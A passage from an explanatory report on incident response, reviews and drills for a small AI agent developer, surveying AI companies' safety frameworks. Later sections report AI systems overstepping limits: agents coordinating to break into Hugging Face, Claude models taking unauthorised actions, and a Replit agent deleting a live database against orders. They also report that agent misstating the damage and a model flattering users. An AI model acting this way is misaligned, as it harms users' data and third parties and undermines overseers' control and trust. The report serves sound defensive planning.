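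Manuele (2017) lists this among the myths of the safety profession. The ratio compares the number of minor and major accidents, but doesn't show that they have the same causes. Suppose 20 of Marram's 30 minor events in a year are stalled tasks and 10 are unwanted changes to files. A stalled task annoys the customer but can't destroy a live database. Fixing all the stalls would cut minor events by two-thirds without reducing the risk of a disaster. Stopping the unwanted changes would cut minor events by only a third, but would make customers much safer.

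In *Triangular fallacy*, Marriott goes further, arguing that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents, and that work on minor ones draws attention away from high-risk events. The concern about attention is a fair warning to a company that might spend its time on stalled tasks. But the claim about causal links seems too strong as a general rule, because the crews of the two flights into Dulles made the same mistake in the same place. The two events shared a specific cause, which nobody could have found by counting incidents.

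After each minor event, Marram should ask whether the same cause could do serious harm at another customer. The cause of the deleted files clearly could, so its repair goes to the top of the list. The company should also not use the yearly number of minor events as a measure of safety, because a fall from 30 to 15 might mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped reporting.

### From small events to large ones

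The file deletion affected one patient customer and was over before lunch. A level 1 incident could bring reporters, lawyers and several days of work. Some skills should carry over, such as assigning roles, finding the right log and writing updates on time. But the finance manager has learned nothing about closing the service for 200 customers or writing a statement that a customer's lawyer may later read in court.

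Emergency services have the same difficulty. According to DomPrep, a publication for emergency planners, routine calls maintain tactical skills fairly easily, but the United States has too few large incidents for responders to set up fully staffed command organisations regularly. Small events can also leave people overconfident, as easy exercises can.

Marram can close part of the gap with planned work. Its next server move will take two days and involve the cloud provider. The team could run it under incident command, with a different commander each day and a written handover in between. Grafana Labs similarly suggests declaring an incident before a software release. Once a year, the company could also send its lawyer a real customer update and see whether she replies within 20 minutes. Marram would still need invented scenarios to practice handling hostile reporters and a third night without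 sleep.

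## Reviewing the response and changing the procedures

The team at Marram spent 20 minutes reviewing its response to the deleted files. An **after-action review** is a structured discussion of what happened in an incident or exercise, why it happened, and what to change. Hospitals usually call it a debrief and software companies a postmortem. The US Army made it official practice in about 1975, as Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues recount in *Debriefs* (2018). Reviews at the Army's combat training centre follow a set order: what the unit meant to do, what it did, why the results were good or bad, what to learn, and what might go wrong the next day.

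### Working through the deleted files

The second engineer leads Marram's review because she had the smallest part in the response. Before the review, the support manager rebuilds the timeline from support tickets, the team's chat, the history of settings changes and the agent's logs, and converts every time to local time. In her notes, she recorded the customer's second message at 11:02, when she read it, but the ticket shows it arrived at 10:36. A team relying on memory would have missed that 26-minute delay. The agent's logs show that the first deletion happened at 9:22, 48 minutes before the customer complained.

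The team then compares what it expected with what happened:

| Step | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the deletions | A monitor pauses the task | The customer noticed; the monitor trips at 20 deletions and this task made 17 across two projects |
| Restrict the agent | Within 5 minutes of the decision | 1 minute |
| Find the task in the logs | No limit set; the engineer would have guessed 5 minutes | 19 minutes |
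| Read the customer's reply | Within 5 minutes | 26 minutes |

Next, the team asks which conditions contributed to each gap. It already knows that the logs are hard to search and that the support software hides answered tickets. It now adds that nobody had practised searching from a customer's description, and that the support manager was keeping the log as well as talking to the customer. Marram's role table allows this, but in a busier incident she would probably have fallen behind on both jobs.

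The last step is to agree on **action items**, changes that each have an owner and a date. Allen and colleagues pass on advice from medical teams to discuss only a few critical issues, soon after the event, and to write down the conclusions. Marram picks three changes: one for each of the two procedural faults, and the rule that makes the agent ask before deleting files it didn't create.

A level 1 or 2 incident needs a longer review, perhaps 90 minutes, held within a week. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends a similar pace, partly because people affected by an outage will make up their own explanations if the company takes months to give one.

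### Why one cause is rarely enough

Google illustrates its advice with an outage that began as routine maintenance. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and an automated process erased the disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. This time the list of the rack's active machines was empty, because none were left. A bug made the next program treat an empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that kind around the world. Few users noticed, because Google had spare capacity elsewhere, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

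The outage depended on the bug, the second run, and the lack of any strict limit on how many machines the process could erase at once. Such a limit would have contained many other bugs too, so adding one may be more valuable than fixing this bug.

In the popular "five whys" technique, reviewers keep asking why until they reach something worth fixing. This produces a single chain of causes that depends on the first question. Asking why the agent deleted the files leads to the model's confusion about folders, while asking why the customer noticed first leads to the monitor's threshold. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, recommend the five whys but also want a plan that addresses every contributing cause. They warn against working only on making a failure impossible when faster detection or rollback could be ready sooner. This advice especially suits AI developers,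 who may never learn exactly why a model did what it did.

A review that lists 15 contributing conditions and treats them as equally important will probably change very little. Marram can rank them by how much harm each repair would have prevented and whether somebody could finish it this month.

### Blame, hindsight and negligence

In a **blameless review**, reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for whatever made the mistake easy to make. By contrast, Google's example of a bad review blames one engineer for the outage, refers to "careless ignorance" and proposes making humans less error-prone. Google argues that people who expect public shaming will cover up facts that the company needs.

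For *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Donahue and Tuohy interviewed American emergency responders, read reports on major disasters and spent a day with 11 senior incident managers. The managers said that agencies fear punishment for admitting mistakes, so they remove from their reports the details that would make a lesson usable.

**Hindsight bias** is people's tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was, once they know what happened. At 10:30, Marram's finance manager restricted the agent for one customer and left it unrestricted for the other 199. This looks wise now because no other customer had lost files. If five of them had lost databases, it would look reckless, even though she would have known the same facts when she decided. The reviewers should therefore write down what each person knew at the time of a decision before they discuss whether it was a good one.

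Some managers worry that a blameless review shields negligence. Suppose an engineer switches off the agent's monitor because the alerts annoy him, tells nobody, and a customer loses data. A review that finds only that "the monitor lacked a safeguard against deactivation" leaves out important facts about what the engineer did. Allen and colleagues warn that poor debriefs can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it, and can leave everyone repeating an inaccurate account.

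The usual reply is that a review should be blameless about honest mistakes, while deliberate or reckless acts belong in a separate process. Aviation already makes a similar distinction, since the waiver for pilots who report their own violations excludes crimes and deliberate acts. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new employee, or a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m., could have made the same mistake. Many people could miss a hidden reply, but far fewer would secretly switch off a monitor. The founders should therefore deal with that engineer separately, and the review should still examine why one person could do it unnoticed. People also remain accountable for the follow-up work, because every action item has a named owner.

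This reply works less well in a small company. The founders who sit in Marram's reviews also set salaries, so staff can't fully separate the reviews from decisions about their pay, however carefully the founders word their promises. Blameless language can also protect the founders. If they postponed a repair twice to finish a sales demonstration, writing "competing priorities delayed the work" hides a decision that only they could have made. The review should record that they postponed the repair, what they knew, and who will decide next time.

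### Whether reviews improve performance

Allen and colleagues report that well-run debriefs can improve a team's effectiveness by 25%. The figure comes from a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), which combined 46 samples with 2,136 individuals or teams. On average, debriefs improved task performance by 0.67 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. For example, if teams without debriefs averaged 70 points in a simulation, with a standard deviation of 10, teams with debriefs would average 76.7.

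If scores follow a bell curve, that moves the average debriefed team from ahead of 50% of the others to ahead of about 75%. The widely quoted 25% appears to be this rise of 25 percentile points, since the meta-analysis's other percentages follow the same formula. It doesn't mean that teams get a quarter more done, and in the example the score rises by less than 10%.

Three studies had unusually large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54. Studies that used objective measures found smaller effects (0.58) than those that relied on ratings (1.07). Many of the studies also didn't assign teams at random, so some of the teams with debriefs may have been better to begin with.

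A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found an average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies. It covers a wider mix of training results, so the figure doesn't show that reviews have become more effective. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for American child-welfare agencies, lists these results as knowledge, teamwork, task performance, and attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence. The Australian Catholic University rates the meta-analysis as fairly low in quality. Keiser and Arthur did not analyse how much the results varied between studies, and their checks for missing unpublished studies gave mixed results.

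The two disagree about what makes a review work:

| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator | Larger effect with one (0.75) than without (0.25), but only two samples had none | Teams do better leading their own reviews; individuals do better with an expert |
| Recordings or other records | Video and similar aids made little difference | Reviews with objective records worked better |
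| A fixed structure | Possibly helpful, but only one sample had none | Made no difference |

Marram can plan its reviews without settling these disagreements. It can lead them itself at no cost, and it should use records whatever their average effect, because its notes gave the wrong time for the customer's message. The meetings can be short. The debriefs in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's samples lasted 18 minutes on average, and longer ones showed no clear advantage.

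The results are harder to apply to a company, because 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations and 28 came from medicine. QIC-WD also notes that most of the rigorous research took place in training. The six samples from real work had an encouraging average effect of 0.56. But a trainee who reviews one simulated emergency and then faces another has a much easier task than Marram's staff, whose next serious incident may come six months later and involve a different fault. The studies also measured how people performed, while Marram wants a review to change its software and runbooks as well. The evidence is good enough to justify 20 minutes of discussion, but the founders can't use it to estimate how many incidents the discussion will prevent.

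### Measuring a handful of incidents

Companies often judge their responses by how long each stage took. Marram could define four times:

| Measure | Starts | Ends | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First harm | The company receives the first sign of it | 48 minutes |
| Time to declare | First sign | Somebody declares an incident | 10 minutes |
| Time to contain | Declaration | The harm can't continue | 10 minutes |
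| Time to notify | First sign | Affected customers get a first message | 22 minutes |

The measured containment time depends on how the team defines "contained". Marram restricted this customer's agent at 10:30 but didn't know until 11:10 that other customers were safe. If "contained" means that the team has checked every customer, containment took 50 minutes.

These times are useful when reviewing a single incident, because people can discuss what caused each delay. Averages over a year are much less useful. Suppose five incidents take 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes to repair, an average of 40. A sixth that takes ten hours raises the average to 133 minutes, even though the other five repairs took no longer.

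*Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič's Google report on site reliability engineering, uses simulations to show that average repair times are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends. Davidovič repeatedly compared two random samples of incidents after shortening every incident in one by 10% (method summarised in Benninghoff, 2025, *Measuring Incident Duration*). The average repair time did not reliably show the improvement, and it sometimes improved when he changed nothing. His data came from three companies, and slides from a USENIX conference show that the smallest had 103 incidents in 2019, about three times as many as Marram has in a year.

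Benninghoff ran his own version to find out how many incidents a company would need to detect a real improvement. In his model, half of all incidents last less than 70 minutes, but one in 20 lasts more than nine hours. He compared geometric means, a type of average less distorted by a few very long incidents, and counted how often a standard statistical test detected the improvement.

| Real improvement | Incidents before and after the change | How often the test detected it |
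|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 each | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 each | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 each | 96% |
| 25% | 100 each | 38% |
| 50% | 100 each | 97% |

With 30 minor events a year, Marram would need 133 years of incidents before a change and another 133 after it to detect a 10% improvement reliably. If its repair times vary as much as those in Benninghoff's model, a real 10% improvement would look like a deterioration in 37% of year-to-year comparisons. Benninghoff wants companies to keep recording durations because they become informative when researchers compare many organisations, but one small company's yearly average is mostly noise. de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the software company Datadog, add that such numbers create bad incentives when incidents are rare. An engineer under pressure to lower the average might close an incident before checking the repair.

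Success rates in drills have a similar problem. Suppose that Marram restores its previous model successfully in five drills out of five. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five drills this is 45%, so nearly half of all restores could fail even if every drill succeeded. Twelve successful drills lower the limit to 22%, and Marram would need 59 to get it below 5%. At four restores a year, that would take almost 15 years. The formula also assumes that every drill tests the same thing, but the model, the tools and the people will have changed many times by then.

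A failed drill is more informative than a successful one because it shows the team something to repair. Marram should therefore record whether a named containment lever worked within its time limit and, if it didn't, why: "Restored the previous model in 52 minutes against a limit of 45, because the backup was in slow storage."

| Question | Cases a year | How Marram can use the answers |
|---|---|---|
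| Did this lever work within its limit? | A few for each lever | Repair the cause of every miss |
| Did Marram notice the problem before the customer did? | About 30 | Read through the misses for a common cause |
| Did the person answer the test call within 15 minutes? | 96 | Calculate a rate |
| Did the action item pass its test by the due date? | About 35 | Treat a growing backlog as a warning |

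### Lessons that organisations keep relearning

Donahue and Tuohy found the same problems in report after report, from Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 to the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Command was confused, communications failed, plans lacked detail, supplies came too slowly and the public got unclear instructions. Their 11 incident managers easily named these problems.

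The managers thought learning usually breaks down after somebody has written the report. An agency has to identify a problem, understand its cause, design a new procedure, practise it and make it routine. Agencies tend to neglect the practice, partly because writing a report makes people feel they have already learned. Under stress, staff go back to their old habits. A chief from Oklahoma City said the next major incident after the bombing showed that they hadn't really learned what they thought they had.

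The study probably overstates the failure somewhat. Donahue and Tuohy read the reports without a formal coding scheme, and problems in categories as broad as "communications" would turn up in almost any disaster. They also acknowledge that some of these problems recur because they are hard to solve. Still, findings in other fields also seem to lead to changed habits only weakly. Lunney and colleagues, drawing on thousands of Google's reviews, call lack of follow-up the most common shortcoming. Google closed its high-priority items faster on average, but among all items still open, those with the second-highest priority had waited almost as long as those with the lowest.

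Procedures can also change quickly. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, American police forces rewrote their tactics for an active gunman within 18 months. The managers credited public pressure, a police department that admitted its approach had been wrong, and a network that sent the new procedure to every force. At Google, a similar incident three years after the disk-erasing outage affected far fewer machines, which the company attributes to the action items from the first outage.

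Nuclear plants have the most formal answer to the problem, known as a corrective action programme. In the case of spent-fuel storage, a US rule, NRC's *§ 72.172 Corrective action*, obliges operators to find the cause of any significant fault and take action "to preclude repetition". (NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.) For power plants, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the inspection procedure in force since September, sets out what inspectors look for:

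- Staff record problems at a low threshold, including small ones.
- The plant looks for the cause, and for the same fault elsewhere (the "extent of condition").
- The plant tracks the actions meant to prevent a repeat of a significant fault until they are complete, then checks whether they worked.
- If the plant postpones a repair, it assesses the delay and considers temporary protection.

Inspectors look for trends twice a year, study at least seven selected problems in depth each year, and send a team every three years. Some of the team's checks go back at least five years, to catch slow deterioration.

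The procedure describes what a good programme does but gives no figures on how many repeat failures such a programme prevents. The programme also takes a lot of time. Inspectors are budgeted roughly 130 to 160 hours a year at each site for these reviews alone, which is more than Marram spends on its whole upkeep calendar, and the plant's own work is additional. The industry has complained about the burden, and in the 2016 bulletin *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed keeping the full process for the most significant problems and letting managers use simpler methods for the rest.

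A small developer can reasonably do the same. At Marram, anybody can add a problem to a shared list in one sentence, but only a few problems become action items. If the company reviews six practice events, two tabletop exercises, four drills and two serious incidents in a year, and each review produces four action items, it will have 56. A team that finishes three a month will end the year with 20 still open. Marram can manage about two or three per review. Lunney and colleagues also recommend closing items nobody will ever have time for, since they distract from the rest.

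Twice a year, Marram should read all its findings together to look for problems that recur across them. In the first tabletop exercise, support took 14 minutes to find the instructions for revoking keys. In the deleted-files case, an engineer took 19 minutes to find a task. In both cases, the information existed, but the person who needed it didn't know where to look.

### Following two faults to closure

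Lunney and colleagues want each action item to begin with a verb, have a narrow scope and make clear when it is finished. "Improve log search" fails this test because search can always be better. Marram writes:

| Fault | Action item | Owner | Due | Test before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the task took 19 minutes | Add the task number to every message the agent sends, and put the search steps in the runbook | The engineer on call that day | Friday | Another engineer finds the tasks behind three sample complaints, each within 5 minutes |
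| A reply stayed hidden for 26 minutes | Set the support software to reopen a ticket when the customer replies | Support manager | Wednesday | A reply from an outside address appears on the main list within 1 minute |

The finance manager keeps the list. Only she can close an item, and only after someone other than its owner has run the test. Otherwise a busy engineer may consider the work finished once the new code is live.

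The support manager changes her setting on Wednesday morning. The finance manager answers an old ticket from her personal email account, and the ticket reappears at once. She then asks, as the nuclear inspectors do, whether the same fault exists elsewhere. The address where outsiders report security problems uses the same software and also hides replies. This fault is arguably the more dangerous of the two, and no customer had complained about it. They change that setting too, close the item, and add a one-minute test to the monthly checks in case an update restores the old settings.

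The other item takes longer. The engineer finishes on Friday, and on Monday a colleague tries the three sample complaints. She finds two of the tasks in three minutes each, but the third takes 12 because the customer describes the project without giving a task number, as real customers will often do. The item stays open while the engineer adds a search by project name and local time and rewrites the runbook to start with that search. On Thursday a third engineer, who has not seen the new version, finds all three tasks within the limit, and the finance manager closes the item six days late.

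Until then, Marram's support manager asks every customer who complains for the task's web link, which contains the number. This is clumsy, but it means that staff wouldn't spend another 19 minutes searching if a complaint came in over the weekend. The finance manager also sets a reminder to look at the next three real complaints and record how long each search took. Three cases are too few to establish an average, but a single search of 15 minutes would be enough to reopen the item.

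## What AI developers have promised, rehearsed and done

Anyone at Marram can check the list of action items to see whether a promised repair happened. Outsiders have no such list for the large AI developers, so they have to compare what each company promised with what it later reported, and study the few real incidents in which the public can follow the response.

### Promises about drills

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from its models (OpenAI, 2023). Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills, recommended at least once a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and help test whether the response could withstand pressure from the company's own business and culture. The second aim is unusual and worth copying. Marram's tabletop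 exercise includes a small test of this kind, in which the chief executive tells an engineer to restart the agent for the largest customer.

The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the schedule. The tenth item in its change log begins "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it would instead continuously attack its own safeguards (red-teaming) and assess how well they work, which it described as a more durable approach. The framework kept a fast track for urgent risks and a round-the-clock rota for security incidents.

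Red-teaming can't fully replace drills. A red team can find out whether a filter blocks a dangerous request, but not whether the person on call knows who may withdraw the model. OpenAI's examples of evidence that safeguards work partly fill this gap. They include how long staff take to fix a newly discovered weakness, and whether people with the right expertise reliably act on a monitor's alerts before significant harm occurs. A company could learn more from such measurements than from a yearly drill that everyone passes, but OpenAI doesn't commit to any of them.

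OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, gives more detail about the response. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity. The first sign of an incident may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and notify the right teams, which contain it and investigate its cause, scope and impact. Like Marram, OpenAI uses one definition of an incident to organise the response and checks separately whether the law requires a report.

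After the investigation, OpenAI works on longer-term repairs and may hold a retrospective "if needed". The company can therefore skip the review, and will probably be most tempted to after an incident that ended well. The research on near misses suggests that people most easily draw the wrong conclusion from those incidents. The framework does not commit the company to drills either. But it is a public summary, and the internal plan may be stricter.

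Anthropic's published promise changed too. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025, an item headed "Readiness" committed the company to procedures for three kinds of event:

- a model reaches a level of capability at which Anthropic has to pause training;
- a security incident involves a model's weights;
- someone finds a severe weakness in a released model, and Anthropic may have to restrict access to it.

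The item ends with "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." It probably dates from Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite of the policy, since the change log lists no later change to it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight governance measures, none of which concerns readiness or exercises. This is not evidence that the exercises stopped, since a company can hold exercises without promising them. Anthropic also now deals with regulatory duties in separate documents. When it announced one of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, it said the framework covers how the company responds to safety incidents.

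How a promise is checked or enforced depends on which document contains it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its scaling policy, so reviewers could check a promise to hold exercises if the policy still contained one. A promise in the compliance framework would have legal backing, because California can fine a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework.

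### What companies say they have rehearsed

The most specific public claim of a rehearsal comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. In its answers to a survey about emergency plans, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Z.ai reported at least one full live drill in the previous 12 months. It also reported a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and a tested ability to roll back to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours.

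In its answer, OpenAI described response leads, on-call rotations and the ability to restrict a model's tools or roll the model back. The parts the institute published don't mention a drill, but OpenAI cited a real rollback, which is better evidence than a drill that it can roll a model back.

These are the companies' own descriptions. Z.ai confirmed seven capabilities but reported no response time or fault from its drill. It could have given the same answer whether the drill exposed a broken backup or everyone read from a script. An outsider would learn more from Marram's note that it restored a model in 52 minutes, against a limit of 45, because the backup was in slow storage.

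In October 2026, Axios's *Scoop: AI companies plot "the day after"* described exercises about the aftermath of a serious AI incident. The planning centred on political fallout rather than technology, and Anthropic declined to comment. Large developers have good reason to prepare for hearings and new laws, but this does not give executives practice in stopping an agent. For a company of Marram's size, the equivalent of political fallout is a few angry customers, which the tabletop exercise already covers.

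Small developers have few published plans to copy. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, includes the heading "Serious incident response readiness" in its template for safety frameworks, which at least prompts companies to write something on the subject. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published policies, including Magic, a start-up that had about two dozen staff in 2024. So a very small company can publish a safety policy. But these policies mainly concern which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and a company can answer that question well without having decided whom to contact if an incident happens overnight.

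| Date | Source | Exercises | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year | Fast track for urgent risks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drills "deprioritized" in favour of red-teaming | Fast track and round-the-clock security staff |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | A promise to run exercises, with no frequency | Procedures for three kinds of event |
| November 2025 | Future of Life Institute, quoting Z.ai | At least one live drill in the past year | Named commander; rollback within 12 hours |
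| July 2026 | Anthropic | No commitment in the scaling policy | Left to a separate compliance framework |
| No date given | OpenAI | No commitment in the governance framework | Written response plan; retrospective "if needed" |

### A model that flattered its users

Twelve days after OpenAI published its revised framework, it had to use one of its containment levers. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI described its response in two posts in 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*:

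- **Before release:** Automated tests and a trial with some users gave good results. A few expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead.
- **Friday 25 April:** OpenAI finished releasing the update. Over the weekend users complained, and staff watched the feedback.
- **Sunday 27 April:** Staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem.
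- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **The following days:** OpenAI published a short explanation and then, on 2 May, a longer one. It said that concerns about behaviour would in future be able to block a release, that it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and that it would announce even small updates.

OpenAI responded in a sensible order, starting with a quick, imperfect measure and then making the slower repair. The rollback took far longer than Marram's target of 45 minutes, but OpenAI had to move hundreds of millions of users without overloading its systems, while Marram has 200 customers.

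A rollback drill would probably not have helped much, because the rollback worked. The weak point came earlier, when the testers had doubts but the numbers were favourable, and nobody stopped the release. A company could rehearse that decision in a tabletop exercise. At Marram, the inject might be: "The new agent passes every test. One engineer says it seems too quick to delete things, but she can't give an example. Do you release it tonight?"

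### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

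If responders to the break-in had paused only the first misbehaving agent they found, hundreds of others would have carried on. When Marram's engineer saw a strange connection from sandbox 17, she cut off all 40 sandboxes before she knew whether the others were involved. The break-in suggests that this is the right response whenever several copies of an agent run side by side.

OpenAI has since described a stricter way of handling alarms. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), its monitoring alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is the right default, because a team that is still unsure has to stop the agent.

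OpenAI also told Axios that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But engineers who improve a monitor after a break-in know what that break-in looked like, so the improved monitor ought to catch it. A harder test would use incidents the engineers had never seen and would also count false alarms.

For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion by software that another company controlled. A company in that position can revoke its own credentials and isolate its own machines, but to get the agents switched off it needs someone at the developer to answer and believe a stranger. Marram could one day be on either side of such a call. A company in Hugging Face's position would contact Marram through its security address, which turned out to be hiding replies. Marram should publish an emergency address for outsiders and make sure that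 messages sent there at night reach the engineer on call.

The consequences lasted much longer than the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court may ask what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which is another reason to keep a timestamped record during an incident response.

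### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic had related problems that summer. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a statement from 31 August, the company gave this sequence:

- On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had let the models reach the internet.
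- On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. This time the testers had given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access on purpose, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.
- By the end of August Anthropic was carrying out a detailed analysis of both.

By the time Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September, it had disclosed a fourth incident of its own. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

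All the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards because the testers wanted to measure what they could do. In the first three incidents, that left the network boundary as the main protection, and somebody had misconfigured it. Checking the boundary before each test might have prevented those three incidents, but not the one at the institute, where the connection was deliberate. That test needed a person or an automated system to watch the model's actions as they happened and stop it.

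Anthropic's changes seem to address both problems. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the company paused outside testing and later resumed it with stronger sandboxes, real-time monitoring and security requirements for outside evaluators. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had paused development over safety concerns and continued once they had new safeguards. As in Marram's containment plan, restarting thus required a set of protections but not a full explanation of why the models behaved as they did.

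Outside testing also makes an investigation harder. In a summary of its practices, Anthropic (2026) states that eligible external evaluators use settings under which it stores none of the content. This protects the evaluators' test questions, but it could also mean that only the evaluator has a full record after an incident. A small developer that hires outside testers should specify in the contract who keeps the logs, for how long, and how quickly the developer can see them. The contract should also require the testers to check the sandbox's isolation before each run and to name a person who can stop the test at any hour.

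### Ninety minutes, after several weeks

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an earlier incident at Anthropic. After an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its systems and had used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

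Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The response was quick, but the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been within reach for about two of them. If "several" means three, the response took about 0.3% of the time that the route was open, so noticing the misuse a week earlier would have shortened the exposure far more than any faster response could.

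The same is probably true at Marram. Someone with a stolen customer key could read source code for weeks without causing an error. An hour spent on an alert for keys used from a new country, or for work that doesn't match a customer's normal pattern, may reduce harm more than an hour spent speeding up revocation. The incident is also a reason to include contractors in the key list, with an end date for each key.

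### Two smaller companies

In 2025, Replit and DeepSeek were too large to meet this report's definition of a small developer, but they were much smaller than OpenAI. Replit is the closest real parallel to Marram because both sell coding agents.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no changes. Lemkin wrote about the deletion on social media. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that he had contacted Lemkin as soon as he saw the post, on a Friday morning. Over the weekend, Replit began separating customers' development databases from their live ones so that the agent could not repeat the mistake. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund, and promised a review and a mode in which the agent could plan and talk without changing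 anything.

The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. Responders should treat an agent's account of the damage as an unverified report. Marram's support staff could easily pass on such a claim to a customer in good faith, so the runbook for lost data should begin with an attempt to restore from backup, whatever the agent has written.

Replit's repairs are a read-only mode and a separate copy for the agent to work on, both of which Marram built in advance. Replit made them a priority only after a public failure. Masad's quick reply probably helped the company, since it admitted the fault and named specific changes within days. The reply also depended on who the customer was, because Lemkin has a large following, and a student who lost a project the same way might have waited much longer for an answer from the chief executive.

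In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's databases. *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information, Including Chat History* reports that the database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. Wiz told Reuters that DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after the warning. But Wiz thought others had probably found it too, because it was so easy to find.

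The researchers had trouble finding anyone to warn. According to Wired, they messaged every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. DeepSeek's chatbot had become famous worldwide that month, and a company that grows so fast can easily acquire millions of users before it has an address for security reports, even though setting one up takes a few minutes. The incident also shows why Marram shouldn't keep full logs longer than it needs them.

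### Why the public record is lopsided

In the incidents with the contractors, Replit and DeepSeek, an outsider raised the alarm. Incidents that outsiders discover are harder to keep quiet, which alone could produce this pattern, so these incidents don't establish that AI companies seldom notice their own failures.

Public cases are good evidence that outsiders sometimes notice incidents first, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens, because incidents found by outsiders may be more likely to become public. Suppose that developers have 100 incidents in a year, discover 80 themselves and hear about the other 20 from outsiders. If they disclose 10% of the first group and 80% of the second becomes public, the public cases will include 8 that developers found and 16 that outsiders found. Outsiders will then have found two-thirds of the public cases but only one-fifth of all incidents.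 These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

Companies also write much more about attackers they caught than about their own mistakes. In one survey, the Future of Life Institute listed eight reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025 on disrupting malicious uses of its models. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The misuse reports are useful to other developers, but they cover only misuse that was detected.

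Published response times are probably biased too. Companies have more reason to publish a response time of 90 minutes than one of nine days, which they may describe only as prompt. They also tend to count from when they learned of the problem, which leaves out any earlier exposure. Anthropic's disclosure is better than most because it gives both the weeks of exposure and the minutes the response took.

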